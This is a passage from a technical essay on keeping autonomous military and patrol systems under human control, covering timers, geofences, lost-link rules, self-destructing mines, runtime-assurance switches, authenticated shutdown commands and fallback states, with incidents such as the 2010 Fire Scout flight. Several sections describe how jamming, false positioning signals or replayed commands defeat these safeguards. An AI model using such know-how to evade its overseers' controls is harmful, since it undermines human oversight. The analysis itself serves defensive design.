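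Operators will miss some false assumptions when they renew the timer. If they notice a false assumption at only half of the renewals, it lasts one extra period on average, which is a day with a 1-day timer and a week with a 7-day timer. Missed checks therefore add less delay with short timers. But short timers require more approvals, and people who approve 29 nearly identical requests in a month may stop reading them. If operators never notice a false assumption, the vessel operates on false assumptions for 20.5 days with any timer in the table.

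The length of a single timer for the whole vessel is also a compromise, because the assumptions behind it go out of date at different speeds. Charts may stay accurate for months, but an area with no fishing boats may stay clear only until the weekend. A planner could set a 24-hour timer for choosing which ships to approach and a 14-day timer for route keeping. At each renewal, the planner could ask the operator only about the assumptions that the function depends on.

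### Geofences

A geofence compares the vessel's position with a polygon, a closed outline of straight lines between stored coordinates. A common test is to draw a line from the vessel to a distant point and count how many times the line crosses the outline. If the number is odd, the vessel is inside.

A vessel that reacts only when it reaches the boundary will cross it before it can stop. The fence therefore needs a margin of at least

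m = e + vd + v² / (2a),

where e is the position error, v the speed, d the delay before the vessel starts to slow down, and a its deceleration. Suppose the patrol vessel travels at 10 knots, checks its position every 10 seconds and slows by 0.05 metres per second every second. With a position error of 10 metres, it needs a margin of about 330 metres. At 20 knots it needs about 1,170 metres, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

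Position error contributes little to this margin while satellite positioning works. If the vessel loses it and switches to dead reckoning with an error of 2% of the distance travelled, the error after ten hours at 10 knots is 3.7 kilometres. A fixed margin of 330 metres would be far too small, so the margin has to grow with the uncertainty in the vessel's position.

A vessel that stops its engines at the boundary can still drift across it. A current of 1 knot would carry it 44 kilometres in a day. The planners may therefore want a geofence that stops the selection of ships but leaves the vessel able to steer.

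The most basic geofence error is a wrong polygon. Somebody may type a coordinate with the wrong sign or copy the outline from an old chart, and the vessel will then enforce the wrong boundary. Inspectors can find such errors before departure by plotting the stored outline on an independent chart, but they cannot check in advance for false positioning signals at sea. If false signals keep the vessel's calculated position inside the polygon while the vessel drifts out, the geofence never triggers.

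### Lost-link rules

Under a lost-link rule, the shore station sends a signal at regular intervals, and the vessel starts a stored response if none arrives for a set time. The response may be to return, hold position or continue.

A longer waiting time reduces false alarms but lets the vessel travel farther unsupervised. Suppose the station sends one signal a minute and 5% of them fail to arrive, at random. If the vessel responds after three missing signals in a row, it will respond needlessly about five times in 30 days. If it waits for five, the expected number falls to about 0.01. At 10 knots the vessel covers less than a nautical mile in five minutes and 10 nautical miles in an hour. Real losses are less regular, because rain or an obstructed antenna can block many signals in succession, so planners should set the waiting time from records of actual outages.

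The waiting time can also differ between functions. The patrol vessel's planners assumed that the link never drops for more than an hour, so a one-hour limit for the whole mission would trigger the response as soon as an outage outlasts that assumption. The vessel could stop selecting ships after five minutes without a link, since that function needs the most supervision.

A link can also fail in one direction. If the vessel still receives signals from shore but its reports do not reach the shore, a rule based only on incoming signals will not trigger, even though the operators cannot monitor the vessel. Having each side acknowledge the other's signals solves this. Forged signals are harder to handle because they can keep the rule from triggering after the real operators have lost contact, so the vessel must verify the sender of each signal.

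An adversary can also trigger a lost-link rule by jamming the link. The response therefore has to be acceptable at whatever time and place the adversary chooses. A vessel that always goes home by the same route, for example, would be easy to intercept.

Stumborg and colleagues ask about precautions that would trigger the lost-link rule less often, such as preventing a system from starting an operation without a link or from entering a place where the link could weaken. They also ask whether an operator can verify that control has returned, so that the system does not continue its emergency procedure afterwards. A vessel on satellite communications can easily avoid areas of poor coverage, but this does not protect it against jamming, which can occur where coverage is normally good.

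### The Fire Scout incident of 2010

On 2 August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, was on a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland, when ground operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes after take-off (FlightGlobal, 2010). The helicopter should have returned to base, but it flew north-west and entered restricted airspace near Washington, DC. It flew 23 miles (37 km), according to a Navy captain's statement quoted in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). The operators regained control by switching to another ground station and brought the helicopter back. Defense One's *Drone helicopter violates DC airspace* (2010) reports that it had flown unguided for more than half an hour.

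Reports differ on how the helicopter should have responded to the lost link. A Navy spokesman, quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*, said that a program should have made it return immediately and land. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) says it should have circled. The helicopter did neither, and the Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let it depart from its programmed procedures. The Register adds that a user's action contributed.

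Engadget attributes the loss of contact itself to a flaw in the software. If that is right, a single flaw may have both cut the link and disabled the response to its loss. Engineers often assume that a safeguard will fail independently of the fault it guards against, and multiply the two probabilities to get a very small number. This is wrong if both failures have the same cause.

The Navy pointed out that its Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006. Those hours are weak evidence that the lost-link response is reliable, because it runs only when a link drops. If links had dropped 20 times in those hours, one failure would be a 5% failure rate. The Navy restricted flights until it had dealt with the fault and developed a software modification. A geofence might have kept the helicopter out of the restricted airspace, but only if it ran separately from the faulty software.

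When every trigger on board fails, the only option left is to stop the aircraft from outside. Engadget compares the incident to one in September 2009, when the US Air Force had to take down one of its own MQ-9 Reaper drones in Afghanistan.

### Drones that stray after interference

In 2026 military drones repeatedly flew into countries that were not their targets. On 8 June a French fighter jet on a NATO mission shot down a drone near the Latvian village of Berzgale, about 30 kilometres from the Russian border. The Latvian army said that Russian electromagnetic warfare had caused the drone to enter the country, but did not say who had launched it (Sytas and Laizans, 2026, *French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace*). The authorities told people in eastern Latvia to shelter indoors, and nobody was hurt.

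Several Ukrainian drones had already strayed into Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania during long-range attacks on Russia, and Ukraine also blamed Russian interference. In May a Romanian jet shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia. Interference is plausible, but the governments blaming it have a stake in the war and have not published technical evidence. It also does not explain every incursion. CBS News' *NATO fighter jet shoots down drone in Romania near border with Ukraine*, from August, describes another case in a long series, and damage or a planning error can also send a drone across a border.

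These cases matter when choosing triggers because interference can affect several triggers at once. False positioning signals can prevent a geofence from triggering, or trigger it in the wrong place. Jamming can block an operator's command to stop. A lost-link rule would still take effect, but if the drone then tried to fly home, it might navigate by a false position. A timer running on its own clock would be unaffected. For a flight that should take four hours, a five-hour timer limits how far the drone can stray, although a fast drone can cover hundreds of kilometres in the extra hour.

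*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists jamming, false signals and changes in the environment after launch among the causes of failure in autonomous weapons. It also warns that disasters have happened in complex systems despite multiple backups, partly because of hidden connections between components. Three triggers that all depend on one satellite receiver give much less protection than three independent triggers.

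### The one-hour rule for sea mines

Governments first wrote rules of this kind for naval mines. An automatic contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, and nobody chooses the ship. Chatham House, a British research institute, considers drifting mines the most likely to damage unintended targets, because the state that lays them usually has no control over where they go. The Hague Convention of 1907 on such mines, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, forbids:

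- unanchored mines, unless they turn harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them
- anchored mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose
- torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their target

The rule for unanchored mines is in effect a lost-link rule with a waiting time of one hour. In a 1-knot current, a mine could drift one nautical mile before it had to be harmless. The rule for anchored mines resembles a geofence, except that a cable sets the boundary instead of coordinates.

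A timer's starting point also matters. Under the convention, the hour starts when control ends, but Chatham House describes it as starting when the mine is laid. These are the same moment for a mine that a crew drops and leaves behind, but not for one that stays attached to its ship for a while. The patrol vessel's "72 hours" could likewise run from departure, the last contact or the last confirmed assumption, which may be days apart.

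The convention's record is poor. It applied only if every state in a war was a party to it, a condition that no war since 1907 has strictly met. States without suitable mines promised to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline. In September 1914 Italy protested to Austria after reports that floating mines had destroyed several Italian fishing boats in the Adriatic. Levie (1972) argues in *Mine Warfare and International Law* that the mining campaigns of both World Wars showed how inadequate the controls were. This history is mostly evidence of whether states followed the rule, and there is little in it about how reliably mines became harmless when they were designed to.

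### Self-destructing mines and bomblets

*Amended Protocol II*, a 1996 addition to the United Nations convention on certain conventional weapons, later set numerical limits on failure for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, so that at most one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If exactly 10% fail to self-destruct, the backup may fail in at most 1% of those. The limits apply to design and construction, and states could delay compliance for older mines by up to nine years. For other types of scattered mines, such as anti-tank mines, the protocol requires an effective mechanism only "to the extent feasible" and sets no percentage.

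Self-destruction requires a clock, a circuit and an explosive to work at the right moment, but deactivation can happen through a part running out. US mines deactivate when their batteries die, within 90 to 120 days according to the Pentagon office responsible for them, even if the clock is broken.

*Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared official claims about these mines with evidence from the 1991 Gulf War. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), a Norwegian-funded study, made a similar comparison for an Israeli-made bomblet, a small explosive that a cluster munition releases in large numbers. The bomblet should explode on impact, and a self-destruct device should set it off if it does not.

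| Munition | Claimed failure rate | Evidence from manuals, later tests or the field |
|---|---|---|
| US scatterable mines | 0.01% fail to self-destruct | 2–5% according to an Army manual; over 7% and over 10% for two versions of one anti-tank mine in an Army study |
| M85 bomblet | Below 1% left unexploded | 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% at three sites in Lebanon |

The Gulf War evidence on US mines is the most disputed. US forces used about 118,000 of them, so a failure rate of 0.01% should have left about 12 unexploded. A contractor that cleared one of seven sectors in Kuwait reported 1,977. The Department of Defense called this count unreliable because it included 746 mines of one type, when US forces had fired only 432 of that type. That is a serious error, but discarding all 746 still leaves 1,231, about 100 times the number expected for the whole war. Other types may have been miscounted too,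 but GAO notes that a Pentagon program manager who visited the clearance operation found its records thorough and accurate, and that the department offered no alternative figures.

A large test supported the claim of 0.01%. The Pentagon's mine office reported testing almost 67,000 mines over 14 years without finding a live one afterwards. That would be strong evidence for a failure rate below one in 20,000 if mines in the field behaved like those on the proving ground. But conditions in the field are different, and Army manuals acknowledge that these mines become less reliable on sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces.

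Part of the gap also arises because testers differ in what they count as a failure, so readers need to know which failures a claimed rate includes. A mine that never armed has failed to self-destruct but is not live. In one test of a US mine system, 66 of 564 mines failed, and the testers classed only one as an unexploded mine that could still go off. King and colleagues reject such a distinction for bomblets, because rough handling can arm an unarmed one.

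King and colleagues identified a flaw in tests of the M85. Testers usually fire the bomblets onto hard ground, where the impact fuze works well, so the self-destruct device is seldom needed. As a hypothetical example, if the fuze fails in 5% of bomblets on hard ground and the self-destruct device fails in 20% of those, a test of 1,000 bomblets exercises the device only 50 times and leaves 1% of the bomblets unexploded. On soft ground, where the fuze might fail in 30% of bomblets, the same device would leave 6% unexploded. A poor backup can therefore pass a test of the whole weapon.

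The fuze and the self-destruct device also failed together. Many of the bomblets King and colleagues examined had been damaged before they armed, by violent ejection, excessive spin or a collision, which stopped both from working. Norway, which funded the study, had a position to defend, because it had already suspended use of its own M85 stocks and opposed an exemption for self-destructing bomblets. The method was cautious, though, since it excluded cases in which a whole container had failed to open properly. M85 bomblets did leave fewer duds than American bomblets without self-destruct devices, although differences in age and manufacture may explain some of that.

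A low failure rate can still leave many failures when large numbers of weapons are used. Norwegian People's Aid estimates in *NOTICE OF RE RELEASE* that a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 unexploded bomblets in southern Lebanon in 2006. It also maintains that no newer cluster munition meaningfully changes the conclusions of the M85 study, which it published.

A navy could apply both lessons to the patrol vessel's timer. Designers could let the vessel select ships only while it has a valid permission that lapses by itself, much as a mine's battery runs down, instead of relying on the timer to send an "off" command. A broken clock or a crashed program would then leave the function off. The same design would be dangerous for collision avoidance, which the vessel needs most when other things are going wrong. Operators will renew the timer on almost every normal day, so it may run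 out for the first time on a real patrol. To prevent this, inspectors should withhold renewals during sea trials, including in rough weather and with the satellite receiver switched off.

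## Switching some or all autonomous functions off

An expired timer or a monitor's alarm reduces a system's autonomy only if a disablement switch on board then takes the function away from the software that was carrying it out. The switch may be a physical device, a small program or a combination of the two.

### From a trigger to a change of mode

Suppose that on day 9 the patrol vessel's radar and cameras detect eleven boats under 15 metres long. A well-designed switch would respond in six steps:

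1. The runtime monitor marks the assumption about people as failed and passes the result to the switch.
2. The switch looks up which functions depend on that assumption, using a table that the planners stored before departure. Here, only the selection of ships to approach depends on it.
3. The steering stops accepting courses from the selection software. If the vessel is already approaching a ship, it breaks off.
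4. Route keeping takes the vessel back to its patrol route.
5. The switch confirms that no further courses from the selection software are reaching the steering.
6. The vessel reports the old mode, the new mode, the trigger and the time to its operators.

The third step blocks the selection software's output instead of sending the software a stop command, because a faulty program may not respond to the command. The fifth step is easy to leave out, but without it the vessel could report that the function is off when the change never took effect.

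### A simple controller that takes over

A vessel can do without selecting ships, but something must always control its engine and rudder. Engineers usually cannot prove that a complex controller, such as route-planning software that learned from data, is safe in every situation. They may be able to prove it for a much simpler controller that only slows the vessel down or turns it away. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, combines the two. Engineers also call this approach runtime assurance. It has four parts:

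- a complex controller, which steers in normal operation
- a simple controller, which engineers have verified and which is always ready to take over
- a monitor, which compares the vessel's state with a safety limit
- a switch, which connects one of the two controllers to the engine and rudder

Engineers have to verify only the last three. The proof still holds if the complex controller contains faults or if a new version replaces it. US Air Force F-16 fighters use the same idea, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground, an automatic system pulls it up and then returns control to the pilot.

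The monitor must act before the vessel reaches the limit. A state is recoverable if the simple controller, starting from it, can still keep the vessel within its limits. The switch therefore has to operate while the vessel is certain to be in a recoverable state when the simple controller takes effect. For a vessel heading straight towards a boundary, it should switch as soon as

D ≤ e + vT + ½bT² + (v + bT)² / (2a).

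D is the distance to the boundary, e is the position error and v is the speed. T is the longest possible time from one check until the vessel starts to slow down after the next check. During that time, a faulty complex controller might accelerate the vessel at a rate of at most b. The last term is the distance the vessel then needs to stop if it slows down at rate a.

Suppose the patrol vessel travels at 10 knots (5.1 metres per second), with a position error of 10 metres, T of 10 seconds, and a and b both 0.05 metres per second squared. The monitor must switch to the simple controller about 380 metres from the boundary. The geofence margin for the same vessel was smaller, about 330 metres, because that calculation assumed a steady speed until the vessel began to slow. If the monitor waited until 200 metres, the vessel could cross the boundary at about 8 knots even if the simple controller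 worked perfectly.

A more capable simple controller lets the complex one work closer to the boundary. If the vessel can turn away within a radius of 150 metres, the switch to the simple controller can wait until the vessel is about 210 metres from the boundary. But turning requires a working rudder and clear water to the side, so the engineers would have to verify more.

The proof also depends on planning assumptions. If the vessel slows 20% less sharply than it did in trials, perhaps because of a following sea, it will overshoot the boundary by up to 80 metres. If a false satellite signal shifts the vessel's calculated position, the simple controller will stop it at the wrong place. Some assumptions, such as those about the presence of a fishing fleet, don't fit the architecture at all because they can't be expressed as a distance that shrinks predictably. For these, the switch depends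 on monitors that make more mistakes.

### Preventing rapid switching

A switching condition can clear soon after the simple controller takes over. Suppose the patrol vessel switches at 380 metres from the boundary and begins to slow at once. About ten seconds later it is travelling at 9 knots and is 330 metres away, but at this speed the formula requires only 320. If the switch then returned control to the complex controller, the vessel could speed up again and set off the monitor within seconds. It would approach the boundary in jerks, with a change of controller each time.

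The remedy is hysteresis, as with a fluctuating alarm. The switch might restore the complex controller only when the vessel is at least 600 metres from the boundary and has been under simple control for ten minutes. After three changes of controller in a day, it might keep the vessel under simple control until an operator intervenes. This also limits what an adversary can achieve by sending a small boat in and out of radar range.

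These rules increase the time lost to false alarms. The hourly monitor raises about seven false alarms per patrol. If ship selection comes back on automatically an hour after each one, the vessel loses about seven hours of it. If only an operator may restore it, and takes six hours on average, the loss is 43 hours, or 6% of the patrol.

### Disabling some functions, for a time or for good

Stumborg and colleagues ask whether an operator can take over only the functions that use force while the system continues to navigate and collect sensor data autonomously. For the unarmed patrol vessel, the comparable function is choosing which ships to approach. The table shows, for each of the vessel's four functions, what would happen if the switch turned off only that function.

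| Function | Effect of turning it off alone | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting ships to approach | The vessel patrols without approaching anyone | Turn it off at the first serious doubt |
| Transmitting reports | The vessel is harder to find, but operators lose sight of it | Turn it off only for a set period |
| Keeping to a route | The vessel holds its last course or drifts | Turn it off only when another controller has the steering |
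| Avoiding collisions | The vessel may hit another ship | Turn it off only when a person is steering with a clear view of the traffic |

Operators can switch off some autonomous functions and keep others only if the functions are separate inside the software. If ship selection and collision avoidance share a program that interprets the radar, shutting down that program to stop ship selection also leaves collision avoidance without radar information. Buyers therefore need to ask for separate functions before anyone writes the software.

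The study mentions only a "soft" switch, which can be reversed. A "hard" switch would be irreversible during the mission, for example because it erases the selection software. A soft switch suits problems that may pass, such as high waves. A hard switch makes sense if someone seizes the vessel, since the captors might also have the codes to reverse a soft one.

An ordinary monitor should operate a soft switch rather than a hard one, because a false alarm that triggered a hard switch would permanently end part of the mission. With hourly checks and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 51%. A rate of 0.01% lowers that chance to 7%, but such a strict monitor would miss many real problems. It is safer to reserve the hard switch for a person or for several independent signs of boarding.

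Automatic reversal can restore a function that is no longer reliable. For example, the waves may drop below the limit after the storm has damaged a camera. The condition for restoring a function should therefore cover everything the function needs, not only the assumption that originally failed.

### Who may use the switch

Stumborg and colleagues ask whether only the people accountable for a system can physically transfer decisions to it, and whether those people can disable, redirect or recall it if they find evidence that it is acting unlawfully or outside its expected technical limits. They also ask whether a weapon's lethal capabilities can stay disabled in peacetime until the system receives a verifiable message from an accountable authority.

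The study also considers the possibility that a higher authority overrides the disablement switch. This seems to conflict with giving control only to the accountable people, unless the superior becomes accountable for the result. The commander also needs to know about any override. Suppose headquarters restores ship selection on day 10 because it wants a closer look at a suspected smuggler. The patrol's commander still believes the function is off and tells a coastguard that the vessel will not approach the fishing fleet. A useful notice would state who overrode the switch, for which function and until when. Headquarters could also wait for the commander to acknowledge the notice before applying the override, although this would cause a delay in an emergency.

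Turning a function off need not require the same authority as turning it on. One operator might be allowed to stop ship selection, while restoring it requires two. For collision avoidance, the stricter rule should apply to turning it off.

The vessel also has to verify that a command is genuine. The shore station can digitally sign each command with a private key, and the vessel can check the signature with the matching public key. Anyone who captures the vessel finds only the public key, which cannot sign new commands. Each command should also carry a higher number than the previous one. Otherwise an adversary could record a genuine order to restore ship selection on day 3 and transmit it again on day 12, after the fishing boats have arrived.

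A signature proves which key signed a command, but an operator can still send the wrong command, and a thief can use a stolen key. A remote switch therefore adds a security risk, because a single accepted message can disable the vessel. If 30 vessels accept the same key, a thief who steals it can stop all 30. Giving each vessel its own key limits the damage, but it also slows down a commander who discovers a software fault and needs to stop the whole fleet.

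Stricter security can also prevent a legitimate shutdown. If an expired certificate or a wrong clock makes the vessel reject valid commands, operators cannot turn off its autonomous functions. One compromise is to let an onboard timer reduce some autonomy without a command, and to require the strongest authentication for commands that increase autonomy.

### Handing control to a person

When an autonomous function is switched off, a person may have to take it over. That person has to notice the request for help, find out what the vessel is doing and decide what to do. Suppose the patrol vessel, at 10 knots, meets a ship coming straight towards it at 15 knots, and needs the last 2 nautical miles to manoeuvre. The operator has 24 minutes if the request comes when the ship is 12 nautical miles away, but less than 5 if it comes at 4 nautical miles. Planners should measure how long their operators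 take to understand a situation, including operators who were busy with something else, and set the trigger early enough to give them that time.

The software should keep control until the operator confirms the takeover. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a system can detect that no operator is available before it transfers control, and whether it can delay the transfer until the risk of losing control is acceptably low. They also ask whether the new operator learns what the system has already decided, since that person is now accountable for those decisions. For example, an operator who takes over a patrol vessel halfway through its approach to a ship needs to know why the system chose that ship.

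Approving a proposal is a much weaker form of control than taking over, as the Patriot crews' mistaken confirmations showed.

Mode confusion occurs when a person is wrong about which mode a system is in and does something that would be right in a different one. An operator who has taken over the steering might believe that collision avoidance is still active and cut across the bow of a ferry, expecting the vessel to correct the course. To prevent this, the screen should show the mode the vessel last reported and how old that report is. If it showed the mode the operator last requested, the operator could not tell when a command had failed to arrive.

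Transferring control gradually gives the operator less to absorb at once. Webb and Hunt propose a range from full autonomy for well-defined tasks, through supervised autonomy, to remote control for complex or morally difficult situations. In one of their examples, a robot watching a building encounters a civilian who needs help to evacuate, and lets a human decide whether it should keep watching or help. The patrol vessel would face a similar choice if it found someone in the water. Webb and Hunt want the team to define the conditions for each change before the mission, especially if the system will make the change itself. This should help people predict what the robot will do.

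However, partial control multiplies the number of modes. Four functions that can each be on or off allow 16 combinations, and four with three settings each allow 81, which is more than any operator will remember. Designers could keep most of the benefit by allowing perhaps five named combinations and training operators to switch between them.

### Sixteen search-and-rescue missions

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) tested how much human intervention helps. Teams of ground robots searched unfamiliar terrain for objects such as ropes, helmets and mannequins representing survivors. Four of the 16 missions were one-hour runs in caves, which the researchers analysed afterwards. The other 12 were half-hour runs on an outdoor course in Brisbane, in six matched pairs. In one run of each pair, an operator could redirect or steer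 the robots at any time, while in the other the operator could only confirm the objects the robots reported.

Each run had 16 objects to find. The table shows how many each team found within the time limit.

| Pair | Operator could intervene | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 16 | 13 |
| 3 | 14 | 7 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 15 | 14 |
| 6 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 79 |

The paper gives the second total as 81, apparently because it includes two objects from the fourth pair that came too late to count. Most of the difference comes from the third pair, in which a new obstacle left only a narrow gap. The robots got stuck there when alone, but the operator in the matching run helped them through. In the other five pairs, the totals were 76 and 72. Intervention therefore helped mainly when the terrain exceeded the robots' abilities, which is also when a changed planning assumption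 would matter most.

Operators who were free to choose rarely took full control, steering directly for about two minutes per run. They spent 70% of the mission time in an intermediate mode, setting priorities or destinations while the robots found their own way. Their involvement also took attention from other work. They took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at newly detected objects, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could not intervene.

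One operator recalled a separate cave run, outside the experiment, in which the operators lost confidence in the robots' autonomy, took over manually, and "caused the robots to roll over and damage hardware". The account shows that taking over can create a new danger. However, it is one person's recollection and does not explain how the robots rolled over, so it is not evidence of how often takeovers cause damage. Robinson and colleagues also cite earlier research in which operators contributed to more than half of robot failures.

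Another account suggests that failing to intervene can also be a mistake. An operator who was not allowed to intervene watched a walking robot enter a grassy area and fall, and thought that moving it away might have prevented the fall. Operators also sometimes wanted to intervene for reasons unrelated to the robots. One felt a greater urge to take over on a day when earlier technical problems had put them in a bad mood.

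The safety record is not enough to show whether intervention helps, since two incidents occurred in runs with intervention and three in runs without. The operators were also experts with about 100 runs each, and less experienced people might intervene less skilfully. No run lasted long enough for attention to fade as it might on a 30-day patrol.

In the Brisbane runs, a safety observer followed each robot and could press an emergency stop. After a safety incident, the robot stayed stopped for the rest of the run, as with a hard switch. When a robot entered a staging area that should have been closed off, staff stopped it, fixed the problem and let it continue, as with a soft switch.

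The patrol vessel's operators have no such observer. A person beside a machine can see it start to tip over and cut its power without a radio link, an authenticated command or working software. A shutdown from 1,500 kilometres away requires all three. If the satellite link, the receiver, the signature check and the switch each work 99% of the time and fail independently, a command succeeds 96% of the time. The vessel therefore needs a monitor and a simple controller on board to do part of the observer's job.

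### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a US Navy test. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy command's preliminary finding that the uncrewed boat had received an "inadvertent command" that turned its engine on. The Navy command did not answer when asked whether the cause was human or technical.

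Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces a fuller account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The crews had set the engines to neutral and turned autonomy off until the boats were far enough out to sea. According to the book, a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that unlocked autonomy mode. In that mode, the boat had to keep 80 metres away from all other objects, but it was still on a tow line. It sped away, slowed, and crossed back and forth in front of the towboat. After the capsize, it turned towards the captain, for reasons that remain unclear, and another towboat moved between them.

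This was a failure of mode control. A rule that makes sense at sea became dangerous because the boat entered autonomy mode under tow, and the captain beside it had no way to take over. People near a machine can intervene only if they can reach a control. The accidental message does not fully explain the accident, because releasing a lock should not turn on the mode it blocks. A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both this accident and a later one involved human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software. The Navy declined to comment.

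The boats later received a physical button that blocks such accidental commands, and a prominent display of their current mode. A signature check would not have helped, because the operator on the dock was presumably authorised to send commands. The button is most useful near harbour, where a crew member can press it after releasing the tow line. On patrol, the boats would have to rely on other safeguards.

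In the later accident, in July, one uncrewed boat stalled during a test. While officials tried to fix a software problem, another boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the stalled boat as adrift and the other as approaching at high speed. Collision avoidance evidently failed or was not active. Because it is unclear which, the accident cannot be attributed to a wrong mode. It does show that stopping one boat can endanger others if they keep moving as planned.

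Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* relays a Wall Street Journal report on a May 2025 Navy exercise to launch 30 drone boats, in which boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The unwanted shutdown left them dead in the water and a potential hazard to other vessels, though the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. If the idling was a protective response, it may have worked as designed and still left the boats in a dangerous place. Crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m., which was possible only because the boats had stopped within reach of a tow.

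## What the system does after its autonomy is reduced

Switching off the patrol vessel's autonomous functions reduces the danger only if what it does next is safe. Unlike the idled drone boats, it could be too far away for a quick tow. If it stopped its engine 1,500 kilometres out, a tug travelling at 12 knots would need almost three days to reach it, and the vessel would drift until then.

What the system does next is its fallback state, such as holding position, returning to base, stopping or awaiting orders. A fallback carries a risk of its own, which depends on conditions just as the risk of normal operation does. If R(f, c) is the risk of fallback f under conditions c, and T is again the most risk the commander will accept, the fallback is acceptable while

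R(f, c) ≤ T.

A stopped vessel endangers almost nobody on an empty ocean, but it is an obstacle in a shipping lane at night. The risk can also rise while the vessel waits. If it stops 5 nautical miles from a reef and a 1-knot current carries it toward the reef, it will run aground in five hours. Planners therefore need to choose fallbacks for different places and times. If no fallback meets T, the vessel should use the one with the lowest risk.

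### Responses to lost command and control

Stumborg and colleagues list several ways a system might respond to losing command and control. They want "pre-determined criteria" for choosing among them, but they do not propose any or rank the responses.

The system can continue with its last instruction if that is the safest option. This works when the instruction is recent and the assumptions behind it still hold. For example, a vessel halfway through overtaking a ship should usually finish the manoeuvre. Continuing makes matters worse if the instruction was a mistake or no longer fits the situation, because nobody can withdraw it.

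The vessel can also hold its speed and course, or loiter, until contact returns. Both make its movements easy for other ships to predict, but a vessel that holds its course at 10 knots covers 240 nautical miles in a day, while one that loiters stays in a small area. Loitering requires fuel and a reliable position, and it is a poor choice if an adversary cut the link and is on the way to seize the vessel.

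Returning to base requires fuel, working navigation and a route that is still safe. The patrol vessel's journey takes about three and a half days each way, so returning after a ten-minute outage would waste a week of the patrol. A damaged vessel that returns also brings its fault into a crowded harbour.

Calling for instructions over an emergency channel can be the fastest way to resolve the problem. The study allows for an insecure channel. An adversary may then read the message and locate the vessel, but digitally signing the replies can still prevent forgery, because signatures also work on unencrypted messages. The channel must not share an antenna or satellite with the one that failed, and someone must be available to answer.

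Self-destruction can keep a weapon or secret equipment out of an enemy's hands. Like any hard switch, it must almost never trigger by mistake. On a vessel, it could kill people who have boarded to help, and it leaves wreckage and fuel in the water. An unarmed patrol vessel could instead protect its secrets by erasing its encryption keys and data.

The remaining response is to continue operating without selecting targets. Stumborg and colleagues ask about several versions, from a ban on attacking any target that an operator has not already selected to a ban on all hostile decisions. The weaker ban still lets a weapon attack a target that a person chose before the link failed, even if the people there have since surrendered. Banning all hostile decisions prevents this, but it also leaves the system unable to defend people it is escorting. The patrol vessel would turn off ship selection, but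 it would still need one of the other responses to determine where it should go.

### The patrol vessel's choices

| Place or moment | Reasonable fallback | Response to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Loiter slowly with collision avoidance on, and return if contact does not resume within a day | Returning at once after a short outage |
| Shipping lane | Leave the lane, then loiter outside it | Stopping or loitering in the lane |
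| Near a coast | Move into open water, or anchor if the depth allows | Holding course, or drifting |
| Low fuel | Head for the nearest safe port or meeting point and call for recovery | Setting out for a base it cannot reach |

The last row depends on a calculation that the vessel has to repeat throughout the patrol. Suppose it burns 500 litres a day at 10 knots. The journey home takes about 1,690 litres, and a 20% reserve raises that to about 2,030. If the vessel starts home with 2,030 litres and a headwind slows it to 8 knots at the same fuel consumption, it will run out about 60 kilometres from base. The vessel should therefore remove "return" from its list of fallbacks before its fuel falls to the calm-weather figure of 2,030 litres.

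Several rows can apply at once, so the planners need an order of priority. A vessel that is low on fuel in a shipping lane should leave the lane first. The table also relies on the vessel's position being correct. If false positioning signals caused the fallback, the vessel could follow the wrong row, so it should check its position against radar and water depth before moving towards land.

### Spacecraft: waiting for the ground

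Spacecraft have the simplest fallback. In safe mode, a spacecraft stops its planned activities, turns off nonessential equipment, secures its power supply, points an antenna towards Earth and waits for instructions. Engineers need power and contact to fix everything else. Safe mode suits a machine that has almost nothing to collide with and that nobody can visit for repairs.

On 4 July 2015, ten days before NASA's New Horizons probe was due to fly past Pluto, a timing flaw in its commands overloaded its main computer. The onboard software switched to the backup computer, put the probe into safe mode and re-established communication after 81 minutes without a signal. A message and its reply took about nine hours, yet the team had the probe back on its science plan by 7 July. NASA reported that the lost observations did not affect the mission's primary objectives.

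The same response during the flyby would have ruined the mission, because the probe could not turn around for a second attempt. The team therefore kept the same hardware but changed the fallback for the days around the encounter. After a fault, the spacecraft would try to recover by itself and rejoin the schedule instead of waiting for Earth.

### Road vehicles: the Cruise collision

Waiting on a road can be dangerous from the start because other vehicles may hit a stationary car. Engineers call a road vehicle's fallback state its minimal risk condition, and the vehicle often reaches it by pulling over and parking.

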